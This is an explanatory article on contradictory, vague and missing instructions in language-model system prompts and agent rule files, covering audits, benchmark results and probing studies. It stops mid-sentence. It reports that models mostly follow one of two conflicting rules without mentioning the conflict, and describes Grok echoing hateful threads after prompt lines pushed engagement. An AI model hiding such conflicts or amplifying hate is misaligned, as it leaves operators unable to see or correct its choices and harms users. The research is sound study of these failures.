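# Contradictory and vague instructions in prompts: what they do to model behaviour and how to test for them

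## What makes a prompt contradictory or vague?

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Companies build products such as customer-service assistants and coding tools on these models, and steer them mainly with instructions in ordinary language. The standing instructions, which the model receives before the user types anything, are called the system prompt. Like an employee handbook, a system prompt may contain two rules that are impossible to follow together, or a rule that depends on a word two careful people would apply differently. These faults can arise by accident, as when someone adds a rule to stop one kind of complaint and doesn't notice that it conflicts with a rule a colleague wrote months earlier.

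### System prompts and user messages

In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. They found that these prompts set an assistant's identity, its tools, its output format, and when it should refuse a request or pass it on. Prompts averaged 5,630 words for chat assistants, 3,878 for coding agents, and 1,368 for narrow assistants built into another product. These averages are rough because most of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed, and nobody could verify their accuracy. Published prompts may understate the length, though. For five of Anthropic's Claude models, the published prompts averaged 3,080 words and their leaked counterparts 20,215. Some gap is expected, because Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives only one version for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic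 does not publish the versions for other chats. Patsakis and colleagues also counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed between consecutive releases of the published prompt for Anthropic's Sonnet models.

The developer, meaning the company or person who builds the product, normally writes the system prompt, and the user is whoever then types into the product. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, calls the developer an "operator". OpenAI's corresponding document, the *Model Spec* (2025), calls the developer's instructions a "developer message" and uses "system message" only for text that OpenAI adds itself. Users may be unable to see the developer's text, so a user who gets an odd reply often cannot trace it to a rule.

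A user's message is also easier to get right than a developer's prompt. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a user typically writes a prompt for one occasion and counts it a success once a single reply is satisfactory. A developer's prompt has to work in many situations that the developer never sees.

### A support assistant with eight rules

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds, and gives it this system prompt:

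- R1: Answer in at most three sentences.
- R2: Give all four standard refund warnings in every refund reply.
- R3: Put each warning in its own sentence.
- R4: Never refund without a manager's approval.
- R5: If the customer is upset, refund at once.
- R6: Be friendly but professional.
- R7: Ask before acting when a request is unclear.
- R8: Do not ask needless questions.

Each line looks sensible on its own. Each is an instruction, or rule: one requirement that an output can satisfy or violate.

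A rule has a trigger, which is the set of inputs it applies to, and for each of those inputs it allows some outputs and excludes the rest. R1 applies to every input, while R5 applies only to inputs from upset customers. Similarly, in an example from Yang and colleagues, a travel assistant's reminder about visas applies only to international trips.

In symbols, let *x* be an input, meaning the customer's message along with whatever else the model has in view, such as the order record. Let *Tᵢ* be the trigger of rule *i*, and *Aᵢ(x)* the set of outputs that satisfy rule *i* on input *x*. Outputs include actions, since this assistant can pay out money. The outputs that satisfy every triggered rule form the common set:

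*F(x)* = ⋂ *Aᵢ(x)*, taken over every rule *i* with *x* ∈ *Tᵢ*

The prompt is in conflict on *x* if *F(x)* is empty, and underspecified on *x* if *F(x)* contains outputs that differ in ways that matter. Both faults depend on the input as well as the prompt, so a prompt that has worked for a thousand customers can still fail for the next one.

Contradictory rules also limit how well any model can comply, however capable it is. The compliance rate of a rule is the share of outputs that satisfy it. If *k* rules cannot all hold together, every output breaks at least one of them, so their compliance rates add up to at most *k* − 1. With two contradictory rules, a model that follows one 70% of the time can follow the other at most 30% of the time.

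### Conflicts and tensions

The most obvious fault is a direct contradiction, where no output can satisfy two instructions together, whatever the input. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted such pairs in test instructions. One example asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. The shop's prompt has no pair of rules that conflict on every input.

R4 and R5 form a conditional conflict, in which two instructions clash only on inputs that trigger both. R5 doesn't apply to a calm customer. For an upset customer, R5 requires an immediate refund, which R4 forbids unless a manager has already approved it. A static audit, which searches the text of a prompt without running the model, can find this conflict if the reader thinks of an upset customer. A dynamic test, which runs the model on chosen inputs and measures compliance, will find it only if the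 inputs include an upset customer.

R1, R2 and R3 are harder to spot. Consider a reply that grants a refund, and take the rules two at a time:

- R1 and R2: the assistant can fit four warnings into three sentences by joining two of them with "and".
- R2 and R3: four warnings take four sentences, which is fine without a limit on length.
- R1 and R3: the assistant can leave out a warning and give each of the others its own sentence.

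When all three rules apply, the reply must have at least four sentences and at most three. This is a joint conflict, meaning that three or more instructions cannot all be followed together, though any smaller set of them can. This one arises only in refund replies, because R2 doesn't apply when a customer asks about opening hours. Checking rules in pairs will never reveal a joint conflict, and checking larger groups quickly increases the number of checks. Eight rules make 28 pairs and 56 triples, while a hundred rules make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

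A model still produces an output when no output would be acceptable. A silent resolution occurs when the model follows one of two conflicting rules without mentioning the conflict. The upset customer gets either her money or a request for patience, and neither she nor the shop learns that the rules conflict.

R7 and R8 are a milder case. They are in tension, as "be brief" and "be thorough" are, but one reply can satisfy both if the assistant asks only when it has to. If a customer writes "please refund the kettle" and the order record shows two kettles, one from last week and one from three years ago, asking which one she means follows R7 but arguably goes against R8. Anyone who calls every such pair a contradiction will report far too many. Patsakis and colleagues found language both for and against asking clarifying questions in 85 of their 407 prompts, and they warn that this does not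 prove a contradiction; the two passages may well apply to different situations. A prompt's author can also resolve the tension in the text. One published prompt from Anthropic has Claude try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and try to keep to one question per reply.

### Vague and ambiguous instructions

How R7 and R8 fit together depends on the word "needless", which is vague. An instruction is vague when its boundary is unclear, so that careful readers disagree on whether an output satisfies it. All of R6 is vague. Some managers would find "No worries, Sam, your refund's on its way!" friendly and professional, while others would find it too casual. A trigger can also be vague. A curt message in capital letters may or may not count as "upset", so it is unclear whether R5 applies.

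The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes these as doubtful cases that give rise to competing verdicts, and offers a simple model of whether a man 180 cm in height is tall. The threshold for "tall" varies along a normal curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so the chance that a man counts as tall is about 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm. The picture of rules as sets can be adapted in the same way, so that some share of careful readers would accept a given output under R6, rather than the output simply being inside or outside the acceptable set.

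This makes compliance with vague rules hard to measure. A validator is a script or a judging model that decides whether an output satisfies one instruction. For R1, the validator can be a script that counts sentences. R6 requires a judging model, and its verdict on a borderline reply is one more interpretation of where the boundary lies.

When a rule is vague, it can be unclear whether it conflicts with another. When He and colleagues built their test set, their annotators revised pairs such as "150–200 words" and "must be brief", because "brief" has no defined word limit. The two rules contradict each other if a reader takes "brief" to mean under 100 words, but not if the reader considers 180 words brief.

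He and colleagues call that pair ambiguous, but in the stricter usage of philosophers and linguists it is vague. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* treats the two as distinct kinds of interpretive uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ambiguous expression has more than one legitimate interpretation. In an example from Askell and Carlsmith, an operator's prompt tells the model to reply only in "formal English" and to avoid casual language, and then a message arrives in French. The operator may have wanted formality and not thought of French speakers, or may have wanted English whatever language the user writes in. Each reading gives a different set of acceptable replies, and the prompt writer fixes the rule by choosing one. To fix "needless", the writer has to draw a boundary, for instance by listing the details that the assistant must look up instead of asking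 for them.

Many rules need both repairs. Most words are both vague and ambiguous, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and choosing one reading doesn't settle that reading's borderline cases. R2 in the shop's prompt is ambiguous because a "refund reply" could be a reply that grants a refund or any reply that discusses one.

### Missing instructions

The shop's prompt has no rule about the language of the reply. If a customer writes in French about opening hours, the common set contains both French and English replies, and the difference matters to a customer who reads no English. This is underspecification, which means that the prompt omits a requirement that matters and so permits several inconsistent behaviours. Yang and colleagues use the term in much the same way. Nothing in this case is vague or ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel in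 the phrase "is an uncle", which has a single meaning that covers both a mother's brother and a father's brother without specifying which.

Every prompt leaves many choices open in this way, starting with the choice of words, and most of these omissions are harmless. An omission is a fault only when it matters which option the model picks. Deciding when it matters requires judgment about the product and its customers, which can't be derived from the set notation.

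### One author or two

All eight rules come from the shop and have equal standing. A conflict between the shop's rules and a customer's wishes is a separate problem. OpenAI gives the example of a store's assistant with instructions to steer customers towards the store's own products, and a customer who asks to buy a competitor's. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, which settles that conflict. R4 and R5 both come from the developer, so that ranking cannot decide between them. A precedence rule could. This is a sentence in the prompt that sets which instruction takes priority when two conflict, such as "R4 holds even when the customer is upset". Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Silent Arbitration*. In conflicts across a hierarchy, they write, the question is whether a model follows the higher-priority source. In what they call co-authoritative conflicts,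 one prompt gives two opposing demands equal authority and no rule for choosing between them.

Definitions of conflict between developer and user instructions do not always work for conflicts within a single prompt. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (2026) defines a conflict as occurring when the user's message introduces constraints "incompatible with or external to" those of the system prompt. A customer who asks for the opening hours in rhyme adds an external constraint, but the assistant can rhyme and still keep to the system prompt's limit of three sentences. This broad definition causes no problem in that paper, which reports a failure only when the reply also violates a system constraint. It would be useless for checking a single prompt against itself, since almost every rule adds something that the others lack.

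## What contradictions have been found in deployed prompts?

Researchers have found contradictions in deployed prompts, but far fewer than automated searches suggest. Programs that look for opposing phrases flag most long prompts, but people who read the flagged passages often decide that a model could follow both instructions. Almost all of these studies examine the text without running a model on it, so they cannot show how a model responds to a contradiction.

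### Opposing phrases in 407 prompts

Patsakis and colleagues ran the broadest search, on the 407 prompts that they gathered in June and July 2026. They used regular expressions, which are fixed text patterns, and flagged a file whenever both halves of an opposing pair appeared in it:

- 286 files (70%) had language calling for brevity and language calling for long or thorough answers.
- 116 files (29%) had a ban on lists and a requirement for lists, tables or similar formatting.
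- 85 files (21%) had language both for and against clarifying questions.
- 15 files (4%) had both safety rules and language about unrestricted content.

The warning about clarifying questions applies to every pair on this list, because a flag does not prove a contradiction. A prompt might ban lists in casual conversation, for example, but require a table for product comparisons. Longer prompts are also more likely to contain both phrases. The true count could still be higher than 286, because fixed patterns miss opposing rules in unexpected wording.

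The collected texts may also differ from the prompts that vendors deployed. Only 31 of the 407 files came from a vendor's own publication, and 341 had no near-copy in the corpus to check them against. If somebody pieced a prompt together from two versions, a contradiction between the versions would look like the vendor's mistake.

Vague wording is even more common, at least by a crude measure. Patsakis and colleagues also ran PromptLint, an existing rule-based checker, which flagged vague quantifiers (words like "several" or "many") in 87% of the files. That figure doesn't measure how many prompts contain a harmful vague instruction. "Several" may be harmless in a description of a tool, and PromptLint doesn't test whether careful readers would disagree about an output. Its other rules also gave reason for caution. The number of overlong sentences it reported rose almost exactly in line with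 prompt length, and it reported exposed passwords or keys in four files where the researchers found none.

### The Arbiter audit of three coding agents

Two rules contradict each other only if they cover the same situation, so identifying a contradiction requires comparing what each rule covers. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, did this for three coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software files and run commands. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, in versions from February 2026. Mason published the audit in March and corrected it in October.

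These prompts come from more reliable sources than most leaked prompts. Mason extracted Claude Code's prompt from the software package that Anthropic distributes, and found Codex CLI's in a public code repository. Gemini CLI assembles its prompt from pieces of code each time it runs, so Mason wrote a program to assemble it with every optional feature switched on. That version may contain combinations of instructions that few users encounter.

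The audit has two parts. The more systematic part covers only Claude Code, whose prompt was the longest of the three at 1,490 lines. Mason divided it into 56 blocks and labelled each with the topics or tools it governs and with its force: whether it requires something, forbids it, advises it or just gives information. Arbiter then applies five rules to pairs of blocks, looking for:

- a requirement in one block for something that another block forbids
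- two blocks that cover the same ground in different words
- unclear priority between two blocks
- a block that depends on another without stating the dependency
- text that appears twice word for word

Ordinary scripts can apply the rules on priority and repeated text. The other three need a language model to judge meaning. Applying all five rules to every ordered pair of blocks would take 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 checks, so Arbiter first discards pairs that could not break a given rule. Two blocks about unrelated tools cannot contradict each other, and neither can two prohibitions. This filter leaves 100 to 200 relevant pairs, but a wrong label can make it discard a pair that does conflict. Because Arbiter compares blocks two at a time, it would also miss a joint conflict like the one among R1, R2 and R3 in the shop's prompt if those rules sat in three separate blocks.

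Mason reports 21 patterns in Claude Code's prompt, four of which are contradictions. All four concern TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a list of tasks. The general instructions require the agent to use it "ALWAYS" and "VERY frequently", but the instructions for commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) include "NEVER use TodoWrite". Mason classes these as direct contradictions. Under the definitions used here they are conditional conflicts, since they arise only when the agent makes a commit or a pull request. Many readers would treat the narrower rule as an exception to the broader one, and Mason suggests writing that exception into the general rule.

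The other 17 patterns are milder. Thirteen are overlaps, such as a rule about reading a file before editing it, which appears in three places with slightly different wording. The copies are consistent, but an author who edits one and forgets the others will create a contradiction. Two patterns concern priority. In one, general advice to run steps in parallel sits alongside a commit procedure with a fixed order. The last two are unstated dependencies. In "plan mode", for example, the agent loses its file-editing tools, while a general rule forbids it from using the command line for file operations. That leaves it no permitted way to change a file, which may or may not be intended.

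One person did all the labelling. Mason's 21 patterns are both the result and the reference for checking the method, so they cannot show how accurate the method is. They also come from one version of a prompt that changes often. By version 2.1.71, Anthropic had divided the prompt into sections with headings and moved many tool definitions out of it.

### What the open-ended readings found

The second part of the audit covers all three prompts and doesn't use rules. Mason asked a language model to read a prompt and note anything interesting, then gave the prompt and the notes to a different model and told it not to repeat earlier findings. Each model also voted on whether another reading would be worthwhile. Ten models produced 116 findings on Claude Code's prompt, three produced 21 on Gemini CLI's, and two produced 15 on Codex CLI's.

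Not all of these 152 findings are contradictions. One, for example, is an empty section heading in Codex CLI's prompt. The models rated 41 findings as merely "curious" and 14 as "alarming", the top grade on a four-step scale.

Two rules in Gemini CLI's prompt conflict. An "Explain Before Acting" rule requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call, while a "Minimal Output" rule limits output to fewer than three lines and forbids "mechanical tool-use narration". Mason concludes that the agent cannot comply with both on any task that takes several tool calls. Three calls, for example, would require three explanations in at most two lines. A test with only one call would miss this conflict, because a single explanation fits within the limit. Mason's conclusion depends on the limit applying to the whole task. If it applies to each message instead, the agent can explain one call per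 message, though it would still have to avoid "mechanical tool-use narration", which is a vague phrase.

Another finding concerns how Gemini CLI has the model summarise a conversation that has grown too long. The summary's fixed format has no field for preferences that the user has asked the agent to save. Mason infers that those preferences disappear, and counts a bug report from Google as independent confirmation. But that report concerned an endless loop in the summarising process, and Google's fix left the format unchanged. The report confirms that the process had a fault, but not that users lost their preferences.

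Mason also found some tensions common to all three prompts. Each tells the model to keep going until the task is finished, but also to ask before acting when a task is ambiguous, much like R7 and R8 in the shop's prompt. Each also lists several sources of authority, such as configuration files and user messages, without fully specifying which takes priority.

The exercise cost $0.27 in model fees, not counting one reading that Mason ran on a subscription or Mason's own time.

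In October 2026, after an external review, Mason corrected three claims:

- *When the readings stopped.* The original paper described the same stopping rule for all three prompts, namely three votes in a row against another reading. Mason had applied it only to Claude Code, and stopped the others at the first such vote. An early stop can miss a lot. On Claude Code, the sixth model added five findings and the seventh added twenty.
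- *Who checked the findings.* The original paper cited human review of every finding and agreement between models as safeguards against invented findings. Mason had recorded no verdicts on individual findings, and the models could hardly confirm one another when their instructions forbade repetition.
- *Whether different models notice different kinds of fault.* This is now only a hypothesis. A single model might produce the same variety if someone asked it ten times for something new.

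As a result, nobody knows what share of the 152 findings are real, and Mason gives no estimate. The audit also did not measure model behaviour, and Mason acknowledges that a contradiction in the text may never lead to a wrong action. The TodoWrite and Gemini CLI conflicts are still useful evidence, because readers can judge the quoted rules for themselves.

### Rule files in software projects

Developers who use coding agents also write standing instructions in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent loads the file at the start of a session, so it works like an addition to the system prompt. Many of these files are public, so researchers can study them without relying on unverified leaks.

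dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, collected such files from 100 popular projects in January 2026. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, look for instructions that contradict each other. It flagged 28 files, and one of the authors confirmed 16 after reading them. In a project called inkline, one passage puts new components in the folder "packages/ui/components", and a later passage puts them in "packages/components". The true number of files with conflicts may be higher than 16, since the manual review covered only what the model had flagged.

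Conflicts were more common in long files. Of the files with confirmed conflicts, 81% had at least 200 lines, compared with 42% of the whole sample. Length alone could produce that pattern, because each added rule can conflict with the others.

Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, checked whether rule files in the same project agree with each other. Some projects keep several such files because different agents read different ones. The researchers drew on 3,387 files from 1,000 projects and compared by hand 386 pairs of sections on the same topic. In 62 pairs (16%), an agent following one section would behave differently from an agent following the other. For instance, one file in Dawarich, a location-tracking project, tells agents to check formatting with Prettier, while another requires a rival program, Biome. The study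 found no contradictions within a single file, but it was not designed to look for them.

Shanto and colleagues count two sections as contradictory only if an agent could not follow both at once. They class "npm install" and "pnpm install", which run different installation programs, as divergent. Half of the pairs also came from sections that apply to different folders or components. So their count of zero contradictions doesn't conflict with the 16 files that dos Santos and colleagues confirmed, each of which contains both conflicting instructions. When two files diverge, the more likely result is that two agents treat the same project differently.

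### How the contradictions get there

In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) found some contradictions that were introduced when developers changed a prompt. They examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 software projects, up to August 2024. The prompts were inside program code, often for a single job such as writing a database query. A language model compared each prompt before and after a change and flagged 205 changes that might have introduced an inconsistency. Two of the researchers reviewed those and confirmed 15, of which eight were contradictory instructions and the rest were faults such as misplaced tags.

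In one prompt, a developer reduced the requested size of code chunks from 400 lines to 150 but left the ending as "Generate the next 400 lines". In another, somebody added "Keep it short!" below a rule that chapters should be "a meaningful length and not short".

Eight contradictions in 1,262 changes is a rate of about 0.6% per change, but the risk adds up because prompts change repeatedly. If every change carried that risk independently and nobody fixed the contradictions, a prompt would have about a 27% chance of containing at least one after 50 changes. This is only an illustration, since the real risk surely varies with the length of the prompt and the care of its author.

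Mason suggests that the general instructions and the commit instructions conflict over TodoWrite because different teams wrote them, or because they were written at different times. This is plausible, but Mason inferred it from the text, without a record of who wrote what. Evidence from public rule files suggests that contradictions don't require separate teams. Shanto and colleagues found that the typical file has a single recorded contributor, and that the most active contributor made 89% to 96% of the recorded changes on average, depending on the file type. Someone working alone can still contradict a rule they wrote months earlier. Vendors' prompts probably have more authors, but outsiders cannot see their editing records.

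Rules also accumulate because people add them after something goes wrong. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% reported changing their rules to correct an AI's mistake, most often by adding a prohibition. Shanto and colleagues found that 48% of recorded updates to instruction files for GitHub's Copilot agent came within 14 days after an agent's pull request had failed or needed heavy review, though they caution that this does not establish why the developers made the change. In the shop's prompt, R4 might have been added after a fraudulent refund and R5 after a furious review. Someone adding either rule to fix the latest problem would have had no particular reason to think about the other rule.

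Hassanzadeh Aliabadi describes this process in a single private project over six weeks in September and October 2026. The project had a policy of turning any mistake that might recur into a written rule or an automatic check. The author logged 118 failures, 23 of which led to a new or revised written rule, and pruned the rules only once. Some of the fixes may have become unnecessary. When the author replayed five old failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model completed four of the tasks, and in three of those it did not make the mistake even without the fix. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from one person's project with three runs per condition.

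Deletion is rare elsewhere too. Tafreshipour and colleagues classed 30.1% of changes as additions and 8.8% as removals. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 rule files, reports that the files grow through small additions, with "negligible" deletions. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026), the most detailed study of the question, followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file rose by an average of 226% over its recorded life. A file that grows by about this much, from 12 instructions to 39, goes from 66 pairs that might conflict to 741.

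Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why a rule is there. Adding a rule is cheap, but deleting one safely requires knowing what it was for, and without that knowledge a cautious maintainer leaves it in. Let *h(a)* be the chance that someone deletes an instruction at age *a*, counted in commits, given that it has survived until then. Chakrabarti treats this as the product of two chances:

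*h(a)* ≈ *e*^(−*ba*) · *s(a)*

Here *e*^(−*ba*) is the chance that someone can still recover the reason for the instruction, *b* is the rate of forgetting, and *s(a)* is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. Because *e*^(−*ba*) shrinks so quickly, the sum of *h(a)* over all ages is finite. A fixed share of instructions therefore survives forever, and the file keeps growing as long as people keep adding to it. Chakrabarti estimates *b* at 0.222, so the chance of recovering the reason halves about every three commits, and roughly 75% of instructions are never individually deleted.

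The data fit this account in one important respect, since the older an instruction is, the less likely anyone is to delete it. If people mainly deleted instructions because they had gone out of date, one would expect older instructions to be deleted more often. However, the evidence from real projects is a correlation, and the 75% figure leaves out wholesale rewrites, which account for 67% of all disappearances. A rewrite can remove old contradictions, but the number of instructions then starts growing again. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a rewrite, it rose by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and by 4.8% per commit afterwards.

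Poor records make it even easier to forget what changed in a prompt and why. Tafreshipour and colleagues examined 931 commit messages and found that 204 (21.9%) mentioned a change to a prompt. Most of those were no more informative than "Update prompts", and only 62 gave any specifics. Chakrabarti found a recorded reason for just 0.9% of the instructions in rule files.

Anthropic's published prompts are an exception to the pattern of growth without deletion. Based on figures from Patsakis and colleagues, an average release in the Sonnet series adds about 840 words and removes about 480, with a replaced word counted as both added and removed. Deleting a rule is also risky, as the "400 lines" example shows, because the author has to find every passage that refers to it. The leaked Claude prompts show more than ten times as much change per release, but Patsakis and colleagues attribute this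 to the unreliability of the leaks rather than to Anthropic's editing.

### Grok in July 2025

In a well-known case from July 2025, xAI publicly apologised for replies that its chatbot Grok had posted from the @grok account on the social network X, and blamed specific lines in the prompt. According to xAI's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces in part, the company removed instructions in a series of experiments to see which ones caused the problem, and identified three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The third asked it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

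According to the statement, these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already brought out, including hate speech in the same thread. This resembles a conditional conflict, because matching a thread's tone breaks a rule against hateful replies only when the thread is hateful. A test on ordinary posts, such as a friendly one about football, could easily have passed. The statement is a company's explanation of its own failure, so it deserves some caution, but unlike the audits above, it connects particular instructions to observed replies.

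The lines also came from a set of deprecated instructions that a code update on 7 July accidentally brought back into use for 16 hours, according to the team's explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Anyone who checked only the current instructions, and not the full text the model received after the update, would have missed them.

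## What does a model do with two instructions it cannot both follow?

The model usually follows one instruction and doesn't mention the other. Researchers have found this in most of the models they have tested, including some that readily identify the conflict when asked. It is much harder to predict which instruction the model will follow, and studies disagree on whether models favour the earlier or the later one.

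### How ConInstruct plants a conflict

To measure how a model responds to a conflict, researchers need to know exactly where in the instructions the conflict is. ConInstruct (He et al., November 2025) is a set of instructions built for this purpose. It started with 100 short "seed" instructions, written by hand for six kinds of task, such as writing an email, drawing up a plan or answering a question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then added constraints of six types to each seed: content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. The finished instructions averaged 139 words, and a model should be able to satisfy everything in them.

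GPT-4o also wrote new constraints to contradict the existing ones. There are nine types of conflict. Six are between two constraints of the same kind, such as two rules about length. The other three are between a phrase rule and a rule about keywords, content or style, such as requiring "Hey buddy, this is gonna be awesome!" in a formal reply. Two annotators corrected the results and a third reviewed them. The researchers then appended the contradicting constraints to the original instructions. This gave them 864 instructions with a single conflict, plus a set of 100 for each number of conflicts from one to six.

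One instruction is to write an email to a software developer requesting a product demo. The email must open with "I hope this message finds you well" and contain exactly five sentences, but the end of the instruction requires at least ten sentences and an opening apology or expression of regret. GPT-4o wrote an email with the original opening and mentioned neither conflict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, pointed out both contradictions and asked which version the user wanted before writing the email.

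### Four kinds of reply

He and colleagues sorted replies to conflicting instructions into four categories:

- The model does the task without mentioning the conflict.
- The model points out the conflict and asks the user to clarify, without doing the task.
- The model points out the conflict, chooses a resolution itself and does the task.
- The model declines for some unrelated reason.

The first category is silent resolution. He and colleagues consider the second the best, because it leaves the choice with the user.

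Six models each gave 600 replies. When the instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-32B did the same in most cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did best, but it flagged the conflict in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and stating its own resolution in 9%.

GPT-4o assigned these labels, including those for its own replies. The researchers checked 400 of them by hand and agreed with 98%. A second judging model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human labels less often (89.5%) and counted more replies as acknowledging the conflict. It classed 54% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies as silent, while GPT-4o classed 72% of them that way. With either judge, though, the Claude models flagged conflicts far more often than GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-32B.

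The Claude models also flagged conflicts more often when an instruction contained more of them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 32% with one or two conflicts to 64% with five or six. This may be because more conflicts give the model more chances to mention one, rather than because it handles each conflict more carefully. With exactly one conflict, the model flagged it 18% of the time. If each conflict independently had an 18% chance of being mentioned, the model would mention at least one 63% of the time with five conflicts and 70% of the time with six (1 − 0.82ⁿ for *n* conflicts), which is close to the observed rate.

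These percentages are fairly rough. The researchers checked the labels on a sample of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies, which covered one to six conflicts. In that sample, 71% of replies acknowledged a conflict, which is higher than either rate above.

### Conflicts inside a system prompt

ConInstruct puts both instructions in the user's message, so the person who reads the reply can also settle the conflict. The shop's upset customer can't settle the conflict between R4 and R5, because those are the shop's rules. A clarifying question would help the shop, but nobody from the shop is in the conversation to answer it.

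Lee and colleagues wrote system prompts that gave models two opposing personas with equal authority, such as a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest, and then set the models ordinary tasks. Across eight pairs of personas and five small or mid-sized models, 22% of replies stated that the personas were incompatible, another 36% mentioned some tension between them, and 42% did not mention any conflict.

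Of the replies, 45% sided with one persona, 30% blended the two, 23% answered from each in turn, and 2% declined or asked which persona to adopt. A judging model scored every reply from −2 (fully one persona) to +2 (fully the other), and 35% of the blended replies had a nonzero score, meaning they favoured one side. In the buyer and seller pair, 62% of the blends leaned towards the buyer. A different judge put the overall share of leaning blends at 54%, so the exact share is uncertain.

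One pair combined a persona that insisted on exact figures with one that insisted on plain language. For this pair, a script could check whether the replies favoured one persona by counting digits, without a judge. Replies to the combined prompt contained far fewer digits than replies from the figures persona alone.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found even less disclosure. They tested 14 open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 122 billion parameters, on tasks suited to a software agent. The instructions were mutually exclusive, such as to write field names in camelCase and to write them in kebab-case. Among the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% also flagged the conflict or hedged. This may be an undercount, because the researchers searched for fixed keywords. The figure also excludes replies that asked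 a question and chose neither option.

These figures are weak evidence about the flagship commercial models of late 2026, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a year old and the newer models in these tests are small or open-weight. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) did test GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, along with 13 other models, on 444 deliberately impossible prompts. One type of prompt bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". Vasileva designed these prompts mainly to find out which constraint a model sacrifices, not whether it tells the user.

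### Does silence mean that the model missed the conflict?

A model can often find the conflict when asked. When He and colleagues asked models directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, Qwen2.5-32B identified nearly every instruction that had more than two conflicts. Yet it almost never mentioned conflicts while doing the tasks.

Lee and colleagues report a similar gap. When asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, models recognised a conflict in 72% of answers, but they declared one in 22% of task replies. However, the 72% includes answers that called the personas "in tension", while the 22% covers only replies that called them impossible to satisfy together. Another 36% of task replies mentioned some tension. Including them raises the task figure to 58% and reduces the gap from 50 percentage points to 14.

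Another problem with this comparison is that a model asked about a conflict has a reason to look for one, while a model writing an email may never check whether its instructions conflict. To find out what happens during the task itself, some researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of its network computes from the text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the model's reply from those numbers.

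Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, used probes to study how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, handles conflicts between the system prompt and the user. In one conflict, the system prompt requires at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. The probes used the model's activations just before the first word of the reply to predict whether it would follow the system prompt, the user or neither. Their performance levelled off by about the tenth layer, at an AUC above 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

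Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested how much of this prediction requires the activations. Some conflicts nearly always end the same way, so the pair of rules alone helps predict the winner. A classifier given only the pair, the style of wording and which rule was in the system prompt predicted the winner with 80% accuracy. The best probe of Llama-3.1-8B's activations reached 97%, and probes reached 95% for Qwen2.5-7B and 93% for gpt-oss-20b.

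In these models, which instruction the model will follow is largely predictable before the first word of the reply appears. The evidence that models represent the conflict itself is weaker. Zeng estimated how much each instruction raised or lowered the score of the reply's first word, and found that the two pushed in opposite directions in 25.61% of the conflicts between system prompt and user. The workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?* gives 17%. The figure might be low partly because it covers only the first word, and a reply of ten sentences and a reply of four can both begin with "The".

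Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried to change which instruction Llama-3.1-8B followed by altering its activations while it wrote its reply. On four kinds of conflict, this raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%, so the internal signal seems to have some effect on the choice. But an adjustment based on the signal that best predicted the choice raised compliance to only 16%, which suggests that signals useful for predicting the choice are not always useful for changing it.

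It is unclear whether any of this applies to two rules in the same system prompt. Zeng also studied conflicting instructions within a single user message, such as pairs where the message attributed one instruction to a majority of professionals. The probes for those conflicts relied on different activation patterns than the probes for conflicts between system prompt and user. A detector that works on one kind of conflict might therefore miss the other.

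### Telling the model to look for conflicts

If models can find conflicts on request, an obvious remedy is to request it every time. He and colleagues put a guiding prompt before each instruction. It told the model to check for conflicting constraints, to do the task if there were none, and otherwise to stop and ask for clarification. They tested it on four models from 2024, with 100 instructions that contained one conflict and 100 that contained none:

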